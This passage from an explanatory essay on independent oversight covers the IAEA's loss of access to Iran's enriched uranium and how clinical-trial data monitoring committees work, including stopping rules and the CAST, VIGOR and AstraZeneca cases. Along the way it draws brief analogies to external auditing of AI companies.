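Japan let the IAEA keep looking until it had an explanation, but Iran has not. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the agency's access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants. The director general's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, June 2026) estimates that in mid-June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. The 440.9 kg contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities.

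On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

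In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by November. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. METR had worried that criticism might make AI companies less willing to invite investigators. Iran's reaction shows why an inspector that depends on consent might hesitate to criticize, though the board voted for the resolution anyway.

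Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all inspections. In June it returned only to the Bushehr power plant, which it visited again in September. Bushehr's operating reactor uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade, so this access reveals very little about the missing stockpile. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). By November 2026, inspectors hadn't seen Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months.

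The agency can still buy satellite pictures. In February it told Iran that it had seen regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The pictures can't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency doesn't know exactly where the new enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

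Iran argues that it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It has complained that the United States is offering up to $20 million for information about its programme, and it wants assurances that the agency will keep its findings confidential. These fears have some basis, because a report on where the uranium is could help someone choose a target. But the agreement doesn't let a country suspend it, and Iran had been restricting access for years before its sites were first bombed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November and said that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

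The board's options are limited. It voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full information and access, in a resolution that the IAEA (2026) published on 10 June. It also said it was ready to settle the timing of a formal report to the UN Security Council, a step it had left open since finding Iran in breach a year earlier. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can block them, and sanctions don't give inspectors access to tunnels.

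In a statement published by the IAEA (2026), Grossi told the board in June that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium. If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kg, they will have to work out whether the bombing destroyed the rest, it lies under rubble, or someone moved it, without seals or camera footage from the past year and a half.

An AI company that locked out its auditor for a few months would leave a similar gap unless someone else kept copies of its monitoring records. A government could require those copies in advance and suspend the company's models until the auditor had access again, while the IAEA has no such power over a country.

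## Committees that monitor clinical trials

A data monitoring committee is a small group of outside experts who review the results of a large drug trial while it is still running. They compare patients on the new drug with patients on a placebo (a dummy pill) or an older drug, then advise the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor doesn't see this comparison until the trial ends. By contrast, an AI company or a nuclear plant usually knows more about its own operations than an outside inspector does.

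Someone has to check the results of a clinical trial before it ends, because the drug may be killing people. But a sponsor that saw the early results could change the trial in response to them, and doctors who heard that the drug was doing badly might stop enrolling patients before anyone could be sure that it was.

### Who appoints the committee and what it sees

The trial's sponsor, or a steering committee it has set up, generally appoints a monitoring committee's members, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a non-binding draft from the US Food and Drug Administration. The sponsor also pays them, as a company pays its financial auditor. *Lecture 4* (2023), from a University of Washington course on trial statistics, describes a typical committee as three to nine doctors, statisticians and ethicists who meet once or twice a year.

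American rules require a committee only for emergency research on patients who can't consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness. The good clinical practice guideline from ICH, an international council of drug regulators and companies, also leaves the choice to the sponsor. Under the guideline, a committee should have relevant expertise, written procedures and "managed conflicts of interest". This part of the guideline took effect in the EU in July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

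The committee and the sponsor agree on a charter before anyone analyses the results, so that neither side can write the rules to fit them. The charter sets out when the committee will meet, what it will analyse, who may attend and what it may recommend. Either side can write the first draft. The FDA prefers the charter to be ready before the first patient enrols, and can ask to see it.

A statistician, who has no vote and ideally works independently of both the sponsor and the committee, prepares the comparison of the two trial groups. The sponsor's staff may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and drop-outs. They then leave, and only the committee members and the statistician discuss how the groups are doing.

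Apart from their fee, committee members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and people with strong views on the drug usually shouldn't serve. Ellenberg (2012) points out in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that the more an expert knows about a field, the more likely they are to have some connection with any study in it. The FDA draft therefore allows some past contact with sponsors.

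Most committees monitor a single trial, so a member's term normally ends when the trial does. The FDA draft sets no maximum term, but it recommends that charters include a procedure for removing members and for telling the FDA the reason. A similar rule for platform audits would have required X to explain to a regulator why it replaced its strictest auditor.

Monitoring committees can only make recommendations. Sponsors almost always accept them, according to the University of Washington, but this is weak evidence of the committees' influence because the most common recommendation is to continue the trial as planned.

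### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Even if a drug does nothing, the patients who take it will do slightly better or worse than the others by luck. Statisticians calculate a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. By convention, they treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a real effect, so a single test at the end of the trial has a 5% chance of a false positive if the drug does nothing.

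If a committee tests after each fifth of the data and stops the first time the p-value falls below 5%, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten tests it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%. Five tests on entirely separate patients would give 23%. The chance is lower in a trial because each test includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree. False alarms add up faster in weekly checks for missing plutonium, where each check covers new material.

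*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the trial ended. Among the 38 trials with answers to a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. An AI company would make the same mistake of checking results without a stopping rule if it tested a classifier every week and announced success the first time the miss rate looked acceptable.

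### Keeping the total at 5%

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Pocock proposed using the same limit at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very high and fall as the data accumulate. The table gives both sets of limits for five equally spaced looks, using figures from the University of Washington, Pocock and a University of Athens exercise. A standard error is the typical size of a chance difference.

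| Look | O'Brien-Fleming limit, in standard errors | O'Brien-Fleming p-value | Pocock p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 0.0158 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.0012 | 0.0158 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 0.0158 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.0226 | 0.0158 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.0414 | 0.0158 |

The O'Brien-Fleming limit at look i is 4.562 divided by √i. The p-values for the five limits add up to more than 7%, but the total risk of a false positive is still 5%, because a chance result that crosses one limit often crosses the next one too.

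The choice between the two sets of limits can determine whether a trial's result counts as significant. In Pocock's example of a lymphoma trial, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and 23 of 67 on two. At the fifth look, the p-value was about 0.039, which would have narrowly met the O'Brien-Fleming limit but was well above Pocock's. Both methods are valid, so the committee has to choose one before it sees the data.

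Most statisticians prefer the O'Brien-Fleming approach because it leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as if nobody had looked at the data early. In one University of Washington example with four looks, limits of this type increase the number of patients needed in each group from 165 to 168, while limits like Pocock's increase it to 195. Pocock now advises against limits like his.

These limits assume that the looks are equally spaced, but committees meet when their members are free and patients don't fall ill on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the permitted error, called alpha, as a budget. A "spending function" fixes how much of it the committee may have used once it has a fraction t of the expected data. A common choice, when the trial allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, is:

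α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.241/√t)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Suppose a trial will end after 200 deaths, and the committee first looks after 58. Then t is 0.29, and the committee may spend 0.003%, which gives a limit of 4.00 standard errors. By the second look, after 110 deaths, it may spend a total of 0.25%. The second limit is therefore 2.81, the value that makes the chance of crossing a limit at either look 0.25%. At the end, the whole 2.5% is available, and the limit is 1.97.

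The committee can add a look at the data and recalculate the remaining limits. But it can't add one in response to results that are close to a limit, because the calculation assumes that the timing of looks doesn't depend on the results.

### Harm needs less proof than benefit

Committees usually demand less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Volunteers shouldn't have to keep taking a drug that is probably hurting them just so that researchers can be certain, even though wrongly concluding that a drug is harmful may deny patients a useful treatment. The FDA draft allows for exceptions. If the drug also seems to be working, the committee may need a more precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit.

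Committees also treat the limits as guides. A limit normally covers one outcome, but members must also consider side effects, the quality of the data and results from other trials. Pocock wrote that doctors could not be expected to let a significance test alone decide. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which advises researchers on how to report trials, uses the term "stopping guidelines". A 2025 ICH draft published by the FDA recommends non-binding limits for stopping a trial that is unlikely to succeed (futility).

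A committee that uses this discretion to continue a trial past a limit for benefit doesn't increase the risk of a false success, but one that stops before the limit and declares success does. Members may not get much help with these decisions. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 charters and found that ten gave numerical limits with no further guidance.

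### CAST: a treatment that killed patients

People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s were already prescribing drugs to suppress these beats. *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that nobody knew whether this reduced the risk. For each patient in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers first found a drug that suppressed the irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo.

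The researchers were so sure the drugs couldn't do harm that they proposed testing only for benefit, at the 5% significance level. The monitoring committee recommended 2.5% instead and added an equally strict limit for harm. It also chose not to know which group was taking the drugs.

By September 1988, 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. The difference was 3.43 standard errors, which exceeded the limit of 3.22 in the plan the committee had just approved, but that plan was not yet in operation. The members decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was taking the drugs.

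By April 1989 the count was 35 to 13. The difference was 3.22 standard errors, above the limit of 2.97 for that meeting. The members asked which group was which and learned that the drugs were causing the harm. They ruled out mislabelled pills and faulty randomisation, then stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

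The seven-month delay probably led to few extra deaths within the trial, since the drug group had 16 deaths or cardiac arrests in that time and the placebo group had 10. But doctors outside the trial were prescribing the same drugs, so a warning in September could have protected many more people.

The committee let the trial continue with the third drug, moricizine, and this time allowed a 5% error rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit. It again chose not to know which group was taking the drug. The trial ended in 1991 after 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment.

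The University of Washington lecture argues that committees shouldn't blind themselves to which group received which treatment. Blinded members fall back on what they already expect, even though they believe blinding makes them objective. A committee also can't demand less proof of harm than of benefit if it doesn't know which one it is looking at.

### VIGOR: the heart attacks that missed the cut-off

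Merck's VIGOR trial compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with arthritis. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, and it did. By November 1999, however, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. With groups of equal size, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors, roughly the same as in CAST in September 1988.

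The committee let the trial continue in December but asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems. The decision to continue could be defended because the trial had only a few months left, Vioxx seemed to protect the stomach, and nobody could tell whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. The committee's handling of the analysis is harder to defend, because the plan counted only heart problems reported up to a date about a month before the trial ended but counted stomach problems until the end.

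As a result, the paper that Merck submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. Patients taking naproxen had four, so the omission reduced the apparent risk on Vioxx from five times as high to just over four times. Readers could still see a large difference, but counting harms for a shorter period than benefits favours the drug.

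Accounts conflict over who chose the cut-off date. In one, Merck at first wanted to wait, then proposed the date when the committee's chairman, Michael Weinblatt, insisted on an analysis. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the paper's authors, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the committee had set it. Both accounts could be partly true if Merck proposed the date and the committee accepted it.

Weinblatt also had financial ties to Merck. *Timeline* (2007), a chronology of the Vioxx affair, reports that in February 2000 he disclosed that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck shares. In March he signed a contract to advise the company for 12 days at $5,000 a day. The chronology contains no evidence that the money influenced him, but he disclosed the shares after the committee's last meeting, too late for anyone to replace him. The FDA's current draft would bar a serving member from holding such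 shares or having such a contract. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine figures

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial of more than 32,000 people. The trial's monitoring committee had seen newer data that put the figure between 69% and 74%. It wrote to AstraZeneca and government officials that the company had used outdated and potentially misleading results, and early the next day a federal health institute made the committee's concern public. Two days later the company published an updated figure of 76%.

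AstraZeneca said in its defence that the 79% came from a planned analysis with a cut-off in February. The revised figure of 76% was also slightly above the committee's range, and with only 190 cases of Covid-19 in the trial, the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. The committee was still right to object, because a company that has newer and less flattering results should disclose them when it announces older ones.

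The committee was unusually well placed to complain. The US National Institutes of Health had set it up to monitor several companies' vaccine trials, so AstraZeneca had not picked its members. The committee also reported to officials as well as to the company. METR, by comparison, had to negotiate with OpenAI over how much it could publish.

### How independent the committees are

Outsiders can rarely check the rules that monitoring committees work under. Eckstein and colleagues asked the researchers behind 18 published Covid-19 trials for their committees' charters and received four. They found others in published papers and through a register of trials, and three more only because lawsuits had made them public. The resulting 13 charters, five of them from commercial trials, are the best available evidence of these rules, though not a representative sample.

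| What the 13 charters provided | Number |
|---|---|
| Protection against conflicts of interest | 12 |
| Access to unblinded results | 10 |
| A deadline for the sponsor to respond to recommendations | 3 |
| A procedure for disputes with the sponsor or trial leaders | 2 |
| Legal protection for members | 1 |

The charters dealt well with conflicts of interest, which sponsors can address when they choose members, but much less well with disagreements between the committee and the sponsor. One commercial charter gave the committee only blinded data and no way to ask for more, so the committee might have been unable to recognise a harm like the one in CAST. In one publicly funded trial, the lead researchers prepared the statistical reports themselves.

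*A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles*, which covers trials in children, found that published papers commonly named the committee members without giving their affiliations or indicating whether they were independent.

Some companies share a monitoring committee. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model*, by Major‐Pedersen, McCullen and colleagues, describes one that monitors drug safety studies for AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Novo Nordisk. Its members receive fees from all four. A member risks less by displeasing one company than if it were the only one paying, but still depends on the industry.

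The two charters that had a procedure for disputes both came from publicly funded trials. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other let the committee disband if it could not settle a disagreement with the sponsor, but barred members from publicly announcing what they had recommended or what the sponsor had decided. A committee that disbanded because it believed the trial was endangering patients therefore couldn't tell the public why.
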